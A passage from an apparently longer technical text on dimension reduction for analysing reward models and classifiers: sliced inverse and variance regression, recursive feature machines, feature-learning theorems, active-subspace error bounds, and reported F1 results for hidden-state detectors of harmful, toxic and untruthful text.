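Even when its assumption holds, SIR can miss a direction that affects the score. Suppose we split the responses in the running example of relevance, length and tone, f = 2x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃², into two slices at the median score. The blend of relevance and length, (2, 1, 0)/√5, averages about 0.77 in the upper half and −0.77 in the lower half. The trade-off between them, (1, −2, 0)/√5, averages zero in both halves because it has no effect on the score. Tone does affect the score, but it also averages zero in both halves because for every warm response, an equally cold one is just as likely and has the same score. The eigenvalues of M are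 therefore 0.59 for the blend and 0 for the other two directions. Using more slices doesn't help, because the same symmetry holds in each slice.

Sliced average variance estimation (SAVE) compares spreads instead of averages. Its first two steps are the same as SIR's. It then computes the covariance matrix V_h of z within each slice and forms

M = [(I − V₁)² + … + (I − V_H)²]/H.

Along a direction unrelated to the score, the variance within every slice is 1, so that direction contributes nothing to M. Tone has a variance of about 1.30 in the upper half and 0.70 in the lower half, because extreme tones raise the score. With two slices, the eigenvalues are about 0.35 for the blend, 0.09 for tone and 0 for the trade-off, so SAVE recovers both influential directions. SAVE requires the linearity condition and also requires the covariance of z given Bᵀz to be constant. Normal inputs satisfy both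 conditions.

SAVE requires more data than SIR because, for 4,096 coordinates, each V_h has 8.4 million distinct entries, whereas a slice mean has 4,096. SAVE is also less sensitive to weak trends. If the mean along a direction is d in one of two slices and −d in the other, and the mean square is 1 in both, the direction's SIR eigenvalue is d² and its SAVE eigenvalue is d⁴. For d = 0.1, these are 0.01 and 0.0001. Running both methods therefore makes sense.

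Labels with two values restrict SIR further, to a single direction, because the two slices are then the harmful and the harmless examples, whose means, weighted by class size, cancel out. Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical linear classifier, gives the same direction, so SIR on such labels is equivalent to a linear probe. SAVE can return more directions if harmful and harmless inputs differ in spread.

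### Estimating slopes from nearby points

Another approach is to estimate the missing gradients. Around each input xⱼ, one fits a straight-line approximation to the outcomes of nearby inputs by choosing a number a and a vector b that minimise

Σᵢ wᵢⱼ (yᵢ − a − b·(xᵢ − xⱼ))²,

where the weight wᵢⱼ shrinks as the distance between xᵢ and xⱼ grows. The fitted b estimates the gradient of E[y | x] at xⱼ. Averaging the products bbᵀ over all the inputs then gives an estimate of C, whose eigenvectors one uses as before. This doesn't require normal inputs, and it finds tone in the running example because it squares each slope before averaging. It also solves the ripple problem. The ripples in 0.01 sin(1000x₂) repeat every 0.006 units, so a fit over a much wider neighbourhood averages them out and gives a slope near zero along x₂.

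Errors in b do not cancel, because C contains squares. If every estimated slope has an independent error of variance v, the eigenvalues in the running example become 5 + v, 1 + v and v. The directions are still correct on average, but the trade-off now seems to have some influence.

The main obstacle is high dimension, because each local fit has m + 1 unknowns and hardly any points are near each other. The distance between two independent standard normal vectors with 4,096 coordinates averages about 90.5, with a standard deviation of about 1. Even the nearest of 10,000 points would be about 87 away, so a "local" fit would cover practically the whole sample. One remedy is to estimate a rough set of directions first, measure distances mainly along those, and fit again.

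### Building the projection into the network

An analyst can also train a predictor that is unable to use more than k directions. The predictor has the form

f̂(x) = g(Wᵀx), with WᵀW = I,

where W has k columns and g is an ordinary small network. The columns of W are perpendicular and have length one, so Wᵀx gives the coordinates of an orthogonal projection. Training adjusts W and g together to reduce the prediction error. Ordinary gradient steps would break the constraint on W, so after each step the training program restores it, for example by making the columns perpendicular again and rescaling them.

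The constraint rules out arbitrary rescalings of W that g could compensate for, but it doesn't determine the individual columns, because g can undo any rotation of them within the subspace they span. Only the subspace is therefore meaningful. With squared-error loss, the target is the central mean subspace.

The gradient of f̂ is W times the gradient of g, so the gradient matrix of f̂ has at most k nonzero eigenvalues whatever the data. The method therefore assumes low dimension, and the analyst has to test that assumption by comparing the error on new examples for different values of k and for an unrestricted network. In the running example, the best network with k = 1 uses the blend of relevance and length and leaves 9 per cent of the score's variance unexplained. A network with k = 2 can fit the score exactly. Training may still stop at a poor solution, because the error is not convex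 in W and g together, so it is worth starting from several random choices of W.

### Recursive feature machines

The recursive feature machine (RFM) doesn't need k in advance. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, introduced it as a way to give an older type of predictor some of the adaptability of neural networks. That predictor, kernel regression, estimates the outcome at a new input from the training examples, with weights that depend on a measure of similarity called the kernel. An example is the Laplace kernel,

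K_M(x, x′) = exp(−√[(x − x′)ᵀM(x − x′)] / ℓ),

where ℓ is a length scale and the matrix M specifies how much a difference along each direction counts. Standard kernel regression sets M to the identity, so all directions count equally. RFM learns M from the data:

1. Start with M = I.
2. Fit f̂(x) = α₁K_M(x, x₁) + … + αₙK_M(x, xₙ) to the n training examples. The coefficients are α = (K + nλI)⁻¹y, where K is the n-by-n matrix of similarities between training inputs and λ ≥ 0 is a penalty that limits overfitting.
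3. Compute the gradient of f̂ at each training input and average the outer products to get Ĉ, the gradient matrix of the fitted predictor.
4. Replace M with Ĉˢ, where the power s > 0 is a setting such as 1/2 or 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a chosen number of rounds. The results are the last predictor and the eigenvectors of its Ĉ.

If the first fit in the running example were perfect, Ĉ would have eigenvalues close to 5, 1 and 0. With s = 1/2, M would have eigenvalues of about 2.24, 1 and 0. Two responses that differ only in the trade-off between relevance and length would then be at distance zero, so the second regression would have to cover only two dimensions instead of three. The gain is larger when there are many irrelevant directions. But if the first fit misses a weak effect, repeating the procedure can reinforce the error, because the new M shrinks distances along the direction of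 that effect and makes it harder to find in the next round.

On 120 small tabular datasets in *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025), average test accuracy was 85.10 per cent with RFM and 83.71 per cent with the same kind of kernel regression without reweighting. The paper also tested RFM on parity problems, where each input has 50 coordinates of equal size and random sign, and the label is whether the product of k of them is positive. For k = 3, SIR and SAVE would find nothing even with unlimited data, because within each class every coordinate averages zero and no two coordinates are correlated. RFM identified the relevant coordinates from 5,000 examples in five rounds. The k = 4 experiment used 50,000 examples.

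The directions that RFM returns describe the predictor it fits. To describe an existing reward model, an analyst would have to fit RFM to that model's scores and check that RFM's predictions match the model's scores on new inputs.

### Detecting harmful, toxic and untruthful text

The best-known application to language models instead fits RFM to labels. MIT News reported in February 2026 that Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Boix-Adserà had published the work in *Science*. The team's earlier preprint gives detection results for the hidden states of three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-2-9B. The tasks were to detect harmful content in AgentHarm (a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents), toxic content in ToxicChat, and untruthful responses in TruthGen.

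The team fitted a predictor at each layer and then combined the layers with a second predictor. Each stage could use RFM or a linear method. They scored each detector by F1, which is 1 for a perfect detector. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that belong to the class) and recall (the share of the class that the detector flags).

| Task and model | Linear at each layer, linear combination | RFM at each layer, linear combination | RFM at both stages |
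|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, Llama 8B | 0.798 | 0.815 | 0.689 |
| AgentHarm, Llama 70B | 0.825 | 0.847 | 0.833 |
| AgentHarm, Gemma 9B | 0.725 | 0.788 | 0.720 |
| ToxicChat, Llama 8B | 0.687 | 0.645 | 0.722 |
| ToxicChat, Llama 70B | 0.754 | 0.733 | 0.751 |
| ToxicChat, Gemma 9B | 0.710 | 0.705 | 0.705 |
| TruthGen, Llama 8B | 0.884 | 0.890 | 0.870 |
| TruthGen, Llama 70B | 0.906 | 0.905 | 0.898 |
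| TruthGen, Gemma 9B | 0.885 | 0.888 | 0.875 |

For all three models, RFM with a linear combination beat the all-linear detector on AgentHarm but did worse on ToxicChat. On TruthGen, the two were within 0.006 of each other. RFM at both stages did worse than the all-linear detector in seven of the nine comparisons.

The preprint also includes detectors that use only the best single layer, where the differences are larger in both directions. On AgentHarm with the 70-billion-parameter Llama, single-layer RFM scored 0.850, the highest of any method, while the best linear probe on one layer scored 0.731. Combining linear probes across layers closed most of that gap. On ToxicChat, single-layer RFM scored 0.048 to 0.082 lower than the best single-layer linear probe. The best of the four detectors that use RFM outscored the best of the four that use only linear or logistic regression in seven of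 nine cases, though by no more than 0.003 on TruthGen.

For these tasks, one linear direction per layer captures most of what RFM can extract. The nonlinear method's advantage is clearest on AgentHarm. The method of combining layers matters about as much as the choice between RFM and a linear probe.

Detectors based on hidden states often did much better than asking a language model for a verdict. GPT-4o's verdicts scored 0.127 on AgentHarm and 0.544 on ToxicChat. On TruthGen, however, Gemma's verdicts scored 0.887, almost the same as the 0.888 for the best detector built on its hidden states. A classifier trained specifically for ToxicChat scored 0.772 on that dataset, higher than every detector in the comparison.

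The preprint also claims good results on hallucinations, including an improvement over an earlier detection method on the FAVA dataset. Such results need to be checked for shortcuts in the data, which a more flexible predictor can learn just as a linear one can. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and Brzozowski (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined leading detectors on another dataset, RAGTruth, and traced much of their performance to a spurious correlation. Once they controlled for it, the leading method did no better than supervised linear probes. On data from a different distribution, all the methods they analysed were close to random.

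### Do trained weights reveal the same directions?

RFM grew out of a conjecture about neural networks. A layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, so the squared length of the result is hᵀWᵀWh. The eigenvectors of WᵀW with large eigenvalues are the directions that the layer amplifies. The Neural Feature Ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of a solution) holds that training makes this matrix proportional to a power of the gradient matrix,

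WᵀW ∝ Cᵅ,

where C averages the gradients of the network's output with respect to h over the training data. If this were reliable, an analyst could read the influential directions directly off the weights. Radhakrishnan and colleagues originally proposed α = 1.

Their evidence is mainly correlations between the entries of the two matrices. For networks that recognised neckties, smiles, rosy cheeks or stubble in photographs of faces, the first-layer correlation was between 0.970 and 0.998. They then trained networks with five hidden layers on 121 tabular classification tasks and found median correlations above 0.85. In the tabular experiments, they started the first layer's weights near zero and subtracted the initial weights before comparing the matrices. Both choices favour agreement, but the weights of a reward model fine-tuned from a language model don't start near zero.

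Radhakrishnan and colleagues also used the gradient matrix to diagnose a network that detected lipstick with 90.79 per cent accuracy. The diagonals of both matrices showed that the network relied on the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test image with one person's lips reduced accuracy by 3.66 per cent, while replacing the eyes reduced it by 27.22 per cent, to slightly above chance. The replacement test is stronger evidence than the correlation because it changes the input and measures the effect.

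Theory supports the ansatz for linear networks, with a different power. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, consider a network that multiplies its input by L matrices in turn, with no nonlinearity between them. If adjacent layers start out balanced, meaning that W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂ and so on up the network, training by infinitesimally small gradient steps keeps them balanced. Substituting these equalities into the product of all the layers turns C into (W₁ᵀW₁)ᴸ, so the ansatz holds exactly with α = 1/L. For layers that start unbalanced, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shrinks the discrepancy exponentially during training.

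Raising a matrix to a power changes its eigenvalues but not its eigenvectors, so the directions would still be correct, though their relative importance would not be. An eigenvalue ratio of 5 to 1 in C becomes about 1.4 to 1 in the first-layer weights of a five-layer linear network, which makes it harder to decide how many directions to keep.

For nonlinear networks, Tansley and colleagues give a small counterexample. Let f(x) = [x₁]₊ + [x₂]₊, where [·]₊ is a rectified linear unit, and let the inputs fall in each of the four quadrants with equal probability. A network with two hidden units represents f exactly, with W = I. Each partial derivative is 1 half the time and both are 1 a quarter of the time, so

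C = rows (0.5, 0.25), (0.25, 0.5).

C has eigenvalues 0.75 and 0.25, and its top direction is (1, 1)/√2. But WᵀW is the identity, so it has no top direction and is not proportional to any positive power of C.

The example also shows that correlation can be weak evidence for the ansatz. Every entry of C equals 0.25 plus 0.25 times the corresponding entry of WᵀW, so the Pearson correlation between the two matrices is exactly 1 even though the ansatz fails. Tansley and colleagues use cosine similarity, which is about 0.89 here, but it can also be high without being informative. In one of their experiments with five linear layers, it was 0.915 before training and 1.000 afterwards.

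A more basic problem with using weights is that the function doesn't determine them. In the counterexample, multiplying the first hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged for every input, so C is unchanged too. But WᵀW now has diagonal entries 100 and 1, which makes x₁ its top direction. Weight decay discourages such lopsided solutions, but the ansatz still fails here because W = I is already the balanced choice.

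### What holds at the end of training

Boix-Adsera and colleagues replace the conjecture with an identity that they can prove. Suppose training minimises the average loss over n examples plus the weight-decay penalty (λ/2)‖W‖², where λ > 0 and ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared weights. At a point where the derivative with respect to W is zero,

λW + (1/n) Σᵢ uᵢhᵢᵀ = 0,

where hᵢ is the layer's input for example i and uᵢ is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to the layer's output Whᵢ. Multiplying from the left by Wᵀ turns each uᵢ into Wᵀuᵢ, which by the chain rule is the gradient of the loss with respect to hᵢ. Calling this gradient gᵢ and rearranging gives

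WᵀW = −(1/(nλ)) Σᵢ gᵢhᵢᵀ.

This is the Features at Convergence Theorem (FACT). It applies to any weight matrix that the network uses only to multiply a vector of activations. It holds for nonlinear networks of any depth, but it requires weight decay and a training run that has reached a stationary point. The right-hand side differs from C because it contains gradients of the loss instead of the output, and it pairs each gradient with the layer's input.

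Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers on images of digits and small photographs, and found that the FACT formula generally correlated more closely with WᵀW at the end of training than the gradient matrix did. They also constructed artificial training problems in which FACT still holds but the ansatz's prediction is nearly uncorrelated with the true WᵀW. To explain why the ansatz usually works, they showed that for a class of kernel predictors, both formulas are sums of the same matrices, one for each pair of training examples, and differ only in the weights. When they replaced the gradient matrix in RFM with FACT, the average accuracy on the tabular datasets was 85.22 per cent, compared with 85.10 per cent for the original. RFM's usefulness as a predictor therefore doesn't depend on whether the ansatz is true of neural networks.

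Reading directions off the weights is also harder for a reward model because most of its weights come from a language model trained to predict the next token. Even if the ansatz held perfectly for that training, the weights would track the gradient matrix of the next-token predictions, and it is unclear how far fine-tuning on preferences would make them track that of the score instead. FACT doesn't solve this problem, since computing its right-hand side requires the training data and a backward pass for each example. With the same number of backward passes, anyone with the weights can compute C directly from the score's gradients, without assuming anything about how training shaped the weights.

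## When a few directions are an accurate summary

The leading eigenvectors of the gradient matrix C identify a few directions to keep, but they do not measure the error from dropping the rest. To describe that error, let the columns of W₁ be the n retained eigenvectors and the columns of W₂ the m − n inactive ones. An input x then has retained coordinates y = W₁ᵀx and inactive coordinates z = W₂ᵀx, which together determine x. A reduced model approximates the score function f using y alone.

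### The best reduced model

Many inputs share the same y, and a reduced model has to give them all one score. The choice with the smallest mean squared error is their average score, the conditional mean

g(y) = E[f(x) | y].

For any other function h of y,

E[(f − h)²] = E[(f − g)²] + E[(g − h)²],

because f − g averages zero among inputs with the same y, so the cross term vanishes. No reduced model can remove the term E[(f − g)²]. It is the variance of f among inputs that share y, averaged over y.

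Suppose an analyst keeps only the blend of relevance and length, t = (2x₁ + x₂)/√5, from the running example, f = 2x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃². The best reduced model is g(t) = √5·t + 0.5, where 0.5 is the average of the tone term. The error is 0.5x₃² − 0.5, whose mean square is 0.5. The variance of f is 5.5, so this one direction accounts for 91 per cent of it.

### A bound from the discarded eigenvalues

C limits this error through a Poincaré inequality, which expresses the idea that a function with small slopes can't vary much. For a random vector z and any smooth function h,

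Var(h(z)) ≤ K · E[‖∇h(z)‖²],

where the Poincaré constant K depends on the distribution of z. To apply it, fix y, so that f varies only because z does. The gradient of f with respect to z is W₂ᵀ∇f, so the variance of f at this y is at most K times the mean of ‖W₂ᵀ∇f‖² at this y. Averaging over y gives E[‖W₂ᵀ∇f‖²], which is the trace of W₂ᵀCW₂, or the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. Therefore

E[(f − g)²] ≤ K(λₙ₊₁ + … + λₘ).

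For standard normal inputs, K = 1. In the running example the discarded eigenvalues are 1 and 0, so the bound is 1, twice the actual error. The factor of two comes from the degree of the discarded term. A function of one normal variable can be written as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated and have degrees 0, 1, 2 and so on. A term of degree d that adds v to the variance adds d·v to the mean squared slope. The bound therefore equals the error if the discarded part of the score is linear, and is twice the error if that part is purely quadratic, as the tone term is. If the discarded part oscillates rapidly, it needs polynomials of high degree, and the bound can be thousands of times the error.

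### What the constant depends on

In 2013, Constantine and colleagues stated that K depends only on the reference distribution. *Generalized bounds for active subspaces* (Teixeira Parente, Wallin and Wohlmuth, 2020) corrected this. The inequality has to hold for the inactive coordinates given the retained coordinates y, so K can change with y and with the choice of subspace, which itself depends on f. A single K for the whole bound has to be valid for every y.

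Standard normal inputs avoid this complication because y and z are independent and z is again standard normal, whatever the subspace. Uniform inputs don't have this property. For a uniform distribution on a convex region of diameter d, K is at most (d/π)². (Teixeira Parente and colleagues print d/π without the square, which can't be right. For a uniform input on an interval of length 10, the function f(x) = x has slope 1 and variance 8.3, which exceeds 10/π, or about 3.2.) A cube with sides from −1 to 1 has diameter 2√m, so the bound is 4m/π², or about 1,660 for 4,096 inputs. This worst case arises when the discarded direction runs along the cube's long diagonal. If the analyst discards only original coordinates, K stays at 4/π², about 0.4. Because K can grow with dimension, Nobile, Raviola and Tempone (2025) conclude in *A function approximation algorithm using multilevel active subspaces*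 that the method suits normal inputs better than uniform ones.

### Correlated inputs

Hidden-state coordinates usually have different spreads and are correlated. For normally distributed inputs with covariance matrix Σ, Teixeira Parente and colleagues give K as the largest eigenvalue of Σ. The resulting bound is valid but often very loose, because it uses the variance along the most variable direction for every discarded direction.

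For example, let x₁ have standard deviation 10 and x₂ have standard deviation 0.1, and let f = 0.5x₁ + 10x₂². The mean squared slopes are 0.25 and 4, so C ranks x₂ first. But x₁ contributes 25 to the variance of f and x₂ contributes 0.02. If the analyst keeps only x₁, the error is 0.02, but the bound is 100 × 4 = 400.

The remedy is to change variables before differentiating. Writing x = μ + Σ^(1/2)u, where μ is the mean of x, makes u standard normal. The gradient with respect to u is Σ^(1/2)∇f, so the gradient matrix becomes

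C_Σ = Σ^(1/2) C Σ^(1/2),

and the bound holds for its discarded eigenvalues with K = 1. In the example, C_Σ has diagonal entries 25 and 0.04, so x₁ now comes first, and the bound for keeping it is 0.04.

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would also have worked here, because the coordinates are uncorrelated. If the axes were rotated by 45 degrees, however, both new coordinates would have the same variance, so rescaling them would only multiply C by a constant, and x₂'s direction would still rank first. C_Σ corrects the ranking in both cases.

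In the original coordinates, the retained combinations are a·x, where a is an eigenvector of CΣ. Computing them doesn't require the inverse of Σ, an advantage over sliced inverse regression when there are fewer texts than coordinates. Moving x along Σa, which may point in a quite different direction from a, raises a·x without changing the other combinations in u. If the inputs are not normal, weighting by Σ is still a sensible correction for scale, but it no longer guarantees K = 1.

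### Heavy tails and separated clusters

The constant K can also be infinite. Teixeira Parente and colleagues consider two independent exponential variables. Suppose the analyst keeps y = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and discards the perpendicular coordinate z. Given y, z is uniform between −y and y, so the constant at that y is (2y/π)². Since y has no upper limit, no finite K covers every y. This happens even though exponential tails are fairly mild. With heavier power-law tails, K is infinite even without conditioning on y.

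Teixeira Parente and colleagues repair the bound by assuming that ‖∇f‖² never exceeds some number L and by raising the sum of the discarded eigenvalues to a power below 1. The new bound shows that the error goes to zero as the discarded eigenvalues do, but it is too loose to be useful. With L = 1 and one of their suggested settings, the error for the two exponential variables is at most about 600 times the cube root of the discarded sum. If that sum is 0.001, the bound is about 60, but no function of these two variables with ‖∇f‖² ≤ 1 has a variance above 4.

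Separated clusters cause a different problem. Suppose a safety classifier's inputs form two equally common clusters, with x₁ near −5 for harmless prompts and near +5 for harmful ones, and a standard deviation of 0.5 within each. Let x₂ be an independent standard normal variable, and let

f = σ(4x₁) + 0.01x₂,

where σ is the logistic function. The score is close to 0 in one cluster and close to 1 in the other, so x₁ contributes 0.25 to the variance and x₂ contributes 0.0001. But the logistic curve is almost flat wherever there are inputs. The mean squared slope along x₁ is about 2 × 10⁻¹³, against 10⁻⁴ along x₂. C ranks x₂ first by a factor of about 500 million, although x₁ decides the class.

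The Poincaré inequality still holds here, but its constant K must be more than 10¹², because keeping x₂ leaves an error of 0.25 and a discarded eigenvalue of 2 × 10⁻¹³. An analyst who assumed K = 1 would wrongly report that the summary was almost perfect.

Differentiating the raw score 4x₁ instead of the probability would solve this problem, but it would not help with a reward model whose raw score is flat within each topic and differs between topics. Sliced inverse regression doesn't rely on slopes and would find x₁.

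### Steep slopes that hardly matter

The opposite failure comes from fine ripples, whose steep slopes can put an unimportant direction at the top of C's ranking. The Poincaré bound doesn't prevent this. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal variables and

f = x₁ + 0.1 sin(50x₂).

The mean squared slopes are 1 along x₁ and 12.5 along x₂, but the sine term in x₂ contributes only 0.005 of the total variance of 1.005. All the conditions of the bound hold, with K = 1. Keeping x₂ gives an error of 1, equal to the bound, while keeping x₁ gives an error of 0.005 and a bound of 12.5. Taking the leading eigenvectors of C minimises the bound over all subspaces of a given size, but here that means keeping x₂, which gives 200 times the error of keeping x₁.

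A jump in the score is an extreme case of steepness. Many practical scores have jumps, including a filter's decision to block or allow a request and a language-model judge's whole-number rating. The gradient of a step function is zero everywhere except at the step, where it doesn't exist. A step therefore adds nothing to C, and the Poincaré bound fails because the function still varies.

An analyst might try to avoid the problem by fitting a smooth model to the scores and differentiating that. Wycoff (2024), in *Surrogate Active Subspaces for Jump-Discontinuous Functions*, shows that the answer then depends on the sample size. He considered a step from 0 to 1 and joined its values at n evenly spaced points with straight lines. One segment has slope n − 1 and covers 1/(n − 1) of the interval, so the mean squared slope is n − 1, which grows without limit as the grid becomes finer. He then fitted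 a Gaussian process, a flexible smooth model, to random samples from

f = 1[x₁ ≥ 0.5] + 6(x₂ − 0.5)²

on the unit square, where the first term is 1 if x₁ is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. With 30 samples or fewer, the analysis consistently ranked the smooth variable x₂ as more important. With 40 or more, it ranked x₁ first.

Wycoff's theory explains the reversal. Suppose one estimates slopes by fitting straight lines to points within a distance r. A jump affects the estimated slopes only at inputs within r of it, but those slopes are of order 1/r, so the jump adds an amount of order 1/r to the mean squared slope. A unit step in one dimension with uniformly spread inputs adds 0.6/r. The mean squared slope along x₂ is 12 at any small r. At r = 0.1 the step contributes 6, so x₂ ranks first, but at r = 0.01 it contributes 60, so x₁ does. As r shrinks to zero, the smooth directions drop out of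 the ranking, leaving a sum over the jumps, each weighted by its squared size and by the density of inputs along it.

Smooth classifiers with sharp boundaries behave similarly. If the predicted probability is σ(kx) and inputs near the boundary have density p, the boundary adds about kp/6 to the mean squared slope. Doubling the sharpness k doubles this contribution, even when nearly all inputs keep the same predicted class and almost the same probability.

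Fitting a smooth model can be worthwhile even when the function has jumps. In a case study on Flee, a refugee-movement simulation with many jumps, Wycoff reports better results from this approach than from dimension reduction without gradients.

In each example in the table, the inputs are independent of one another. The third function comes from a 2016 paper by Constantine and colleagues, who give its larger mean squared slope as 526.4. The exact value is (10π)²/2, or about 493.5.

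| Function | Mean squared slope along x₁ | Mean squared slope along x₂ | Error keeping x₁ only | Error keeping x₂ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + 0.1 sin(50x₂) | 1 | 12.5 | 0.005 | 1 |
| σ(4x₁) + 0.01x₂, two clusters | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.25 |
| 5x₁ + sin(10πx₂) | 25 | 493.5 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 1[x₁ ≥ 0.5] + 6(x₂ − 0.5)² | 0 | 12 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

C ranks x₂ first every time, but keeping x₁ gives the smaller error.

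### The error from estimated directions

So far the eigenvectors have been exact, whereas in practice they come from a limited number of gradients. If the estimated subspace lies at a distance ε from the true one, the 2013 analysis by Constantine and colleagues gives the bound

K(ε√(λ₁ + … + λₙ) + √(λₙ₊₁ + … + λₘ))².

The large eigenvalues now appear in the bound because a tilted subspace discards part of the influential directions. In the running example, the top direction estimated from a sample of three responses tilted 17 degrees towards tone, so ε is about 0.3 and the bound rises from 1 to 2.8. The actual error of the best reduced model is 0.94 along the tilted direction, compared with 0.5 along the exact one.

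A more direct calculation avoids ε. As Nobile and colleagues state it, the Poincaré argument works for any fixed subspace. The mean squared error is at most K times the mean squared length of the part of the gradient outside the subspace. An analyst can estimate this mean squared length by drawing new inputs, computing the gradient at each, removing the component within the subspace and averaging the squared length of the remainder. For the tilted direction, the true average is 1.35, so the bound is less than half of 2.8.

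This check needs new gradients because the eigenvectors of a sample matrix fit the gradients in that sample better than they fit others, so their leftover parts are too short on average. If an analyst computes 500 gradients and keeps 500 directions, nothing is left over in the sample, whatever the model.

### Looking for a better subspace

The best subspace for a reduced model is the one that minimises the error itself. Constantine and colleagues asked in 2016 how close the active subspace comes to this. Let R be half the mean squared error of the best reduced model, viewed as a function of the subspace. They prove, for standard normal inputs and gradients no longer than L, that the slope of R as the subspace rotates is at most

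L(2√m + √(m − n)) · √(λₙ₊₁ + … + λₘ).

When the discarded eigenvalues are small, the active subspace is nearly stationary, meaning that a small rotation hardly changes the error. In high dimensions, the eigenvalues have to be very small because the factor in front of the square root is large. For 4,096 inputs and ten retained directions, it is about 192L.

A nearly stationary point may also be far from the best one. For the function 5x₁ + sin(10πx₂), the active subspace is the x₂ axis, which is a local minimum of the error. Keeping x₁ instead would cut the error by a factor of 50, but an optimiser that starts from the active subspace and moves in small steps will probably stay there, because every small rotation increases the error.

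The same paper tests the active subspace as a starting point for approximating a simulation of the drag on an aircraft wing section with 18 shape parameters. Constantine and colleagues fitted a polynomial in one to four linear combinations of the parameters. They alternated between adjusting the polynomial and rotating the subspace, starting from the active subspace, from random subspaces or from the first few original coordinates. On the training data, the active subspace was the best starting point in every case, and an estimate from ten gradients did about as well as one from 20,000.

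On 10,000 held-out simulations, however, all the starting points gave roughly the same error after 20 rounds, with a slight advantage for the active subspace in most cases. The gradients mainly saved computation, because the rotation step could make up for a poor start. Going from one direction to four roughly halved the test error. A plot against a single direction showed drag rising steadily along it, but the predictions could be off by about 25 per cent. Constantine and colleagues note that the plot is useful for understanding the trend, but that an error this large may be too much for optimising the reduced model.

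### Local and global subspaces

A score can depend on one direction near every input and still have no accurate low-dimensional summary overall. For example, if f = ‖x‖²/2 with 100 independent standard normal inputs, the gradient at x is x itself, so C is the identity matrix and any single direction accounts for only 1 per cent of the score's variance. But for small variations around a typical input x₀ of length 10, with standard deviation 0.1 in each coordinate, the direction of x₀ accounts for 99.5 per cent of the variance, because the score is nearly linear over such a short distance. Matrices computed around one image at a time, as in the digit-classifier study by Ji, Ren and Law, describe local behaviour, so they don't show that one small subspace works for all images.

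The prompt could cause the same split in a reward model. Suppose half the prompts ask for code, which the model scores by correctness x₁, and half ask for poems, which it scores by style x₂. Both features are independent standard normal variables. Each type of prompt has one influential direction, but over all prompts C has two equal eigenvalues of 0.5. Even with both directions kept, the best reduced model without the prompt type is (x₁ + x₂)/2, which leaves half the variance unexplained. If the hidden states for code and poems form separate clusters and the score doesn't change with small movements towards the other cluster, the direction between them has an eigenvalue close to zero, so the reduction would drop it. A separate subspace for each type of prompt would solve the problem if the analyst can identify the types.

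In the earlier example with two clusters and f = σ(4x₁) + 0.01x₂, the score within either cluster depends almost entirely on x₂. C averages local slopes, so it captures this local dependence but misses the difference between clusters.

### Testing a reduced model

Nobody knows K for a language model's hidden states, so an analyst can't use the bound to certify a reduced model, but can measure its error directly.

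1. Divide the texts into three sets: one for computing the directions, one for fitting and one for testing. Keep all the responses to a prompt in the same set.
2. Compute the retained coordinates y and fit a flexible regression from y to the score on the fitting set.
3. Measure the mean squared error on the test set and divide it by the variance of the score there. The result is the share of the variance that the reduced model leaves unexplained.
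4. Resample the inactive coordinates, as described below, to find out how much of that error comes from the discarded directions and how much from a poor fit.
5. Repeat the procedure with random subspaces and with the leading principal components of the inputs, keeping the same number of directions.

For a reward model, step 3 should use the difference in score between two responses to the same prompt. Otherwise a useless summary can look accurate. If the running example's score also includes the prompt-difficulty term 10q, a reduced model that keeps only q explains 100 of the 105.5 units of variance but can't rank two responses to the same prompt.

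Resampling estimates the error of the best reduced model, E[(f − g)²], without fitting a model. For each input with coordinates (y, z), the analyst draws a new z′ from the distribution of inactive coordinates given y and computes the difference between f(y, z) and f(y, z′). Half the mean squared difference equals the error. In the running example, the mean squared difference is 1, which gives the correct error of 0.5. If the fitted regression has a test error of 0.8, the remaining 0.3 comes from the fit, and a better regression could remove it.

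The reduced model can also be the average score over several draws of z′. With N draws, the 2013 bound of Constantine and colleagues grows only by a factor of 1 + 1/N, so a few draws are enough when the inactive directions matter little. Teixeira Parente (2019), in *A probabilistic framework for approximating functions in active subspaces*, adds that this reduced model and its average over the reference distribution are both random. The analyst should therefore repeat the calculation with fresh draws and report the spread.

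The draws must be conditional on y, because shuffling z among the texts can create combinations that never occur. For example, let x₁ and x₂ be standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.9, and let f = x₁ + (x₁ − x₂)². If the analyst keeps only x₁, the true error is 0.08. Drawing x₂ independently of x₁ produces many inputs in which the two differ widely, and the same calculation then gives 5.6.

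The conditional distribution has a simple formula for normally distributed inputs but not for hidden states, and a vector assembled from two texts may not correspond to any text. In practice, one can instead search a large collection for pairs of real texts with nearly equal y and compare their scores. This works well for one or two directions, where close matches are common. With ten directions, even the closest matches may differ noticeably in y, and the comparison then overstates the error.

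The comparisons in step 5 would expose both failures described above. With f = x₁ + 0.1 sin(50x₂), the active direction leaves 99.5 per cent of the variance unexplained, whereas a random direction in the plane leaves about half on average. In the cluster example, the active direction again explains almost none of the variance, whereas the first principal component, x₁, explains more than 99.9 per cent.

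Random subspaces are a weak baseline in high dimensions. If the score is linear in 4,096 independent standardised inputs, ten random directions capture about 0.24 per cent of its variance on average. Principal components are usually a stronger baseline, and if they do as well as the active subspace, using gradients has added little. The wing-section study compared its active subspace with random subspaces and single coordinates, but not with principal components.

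### Averages do not cover the highest scores

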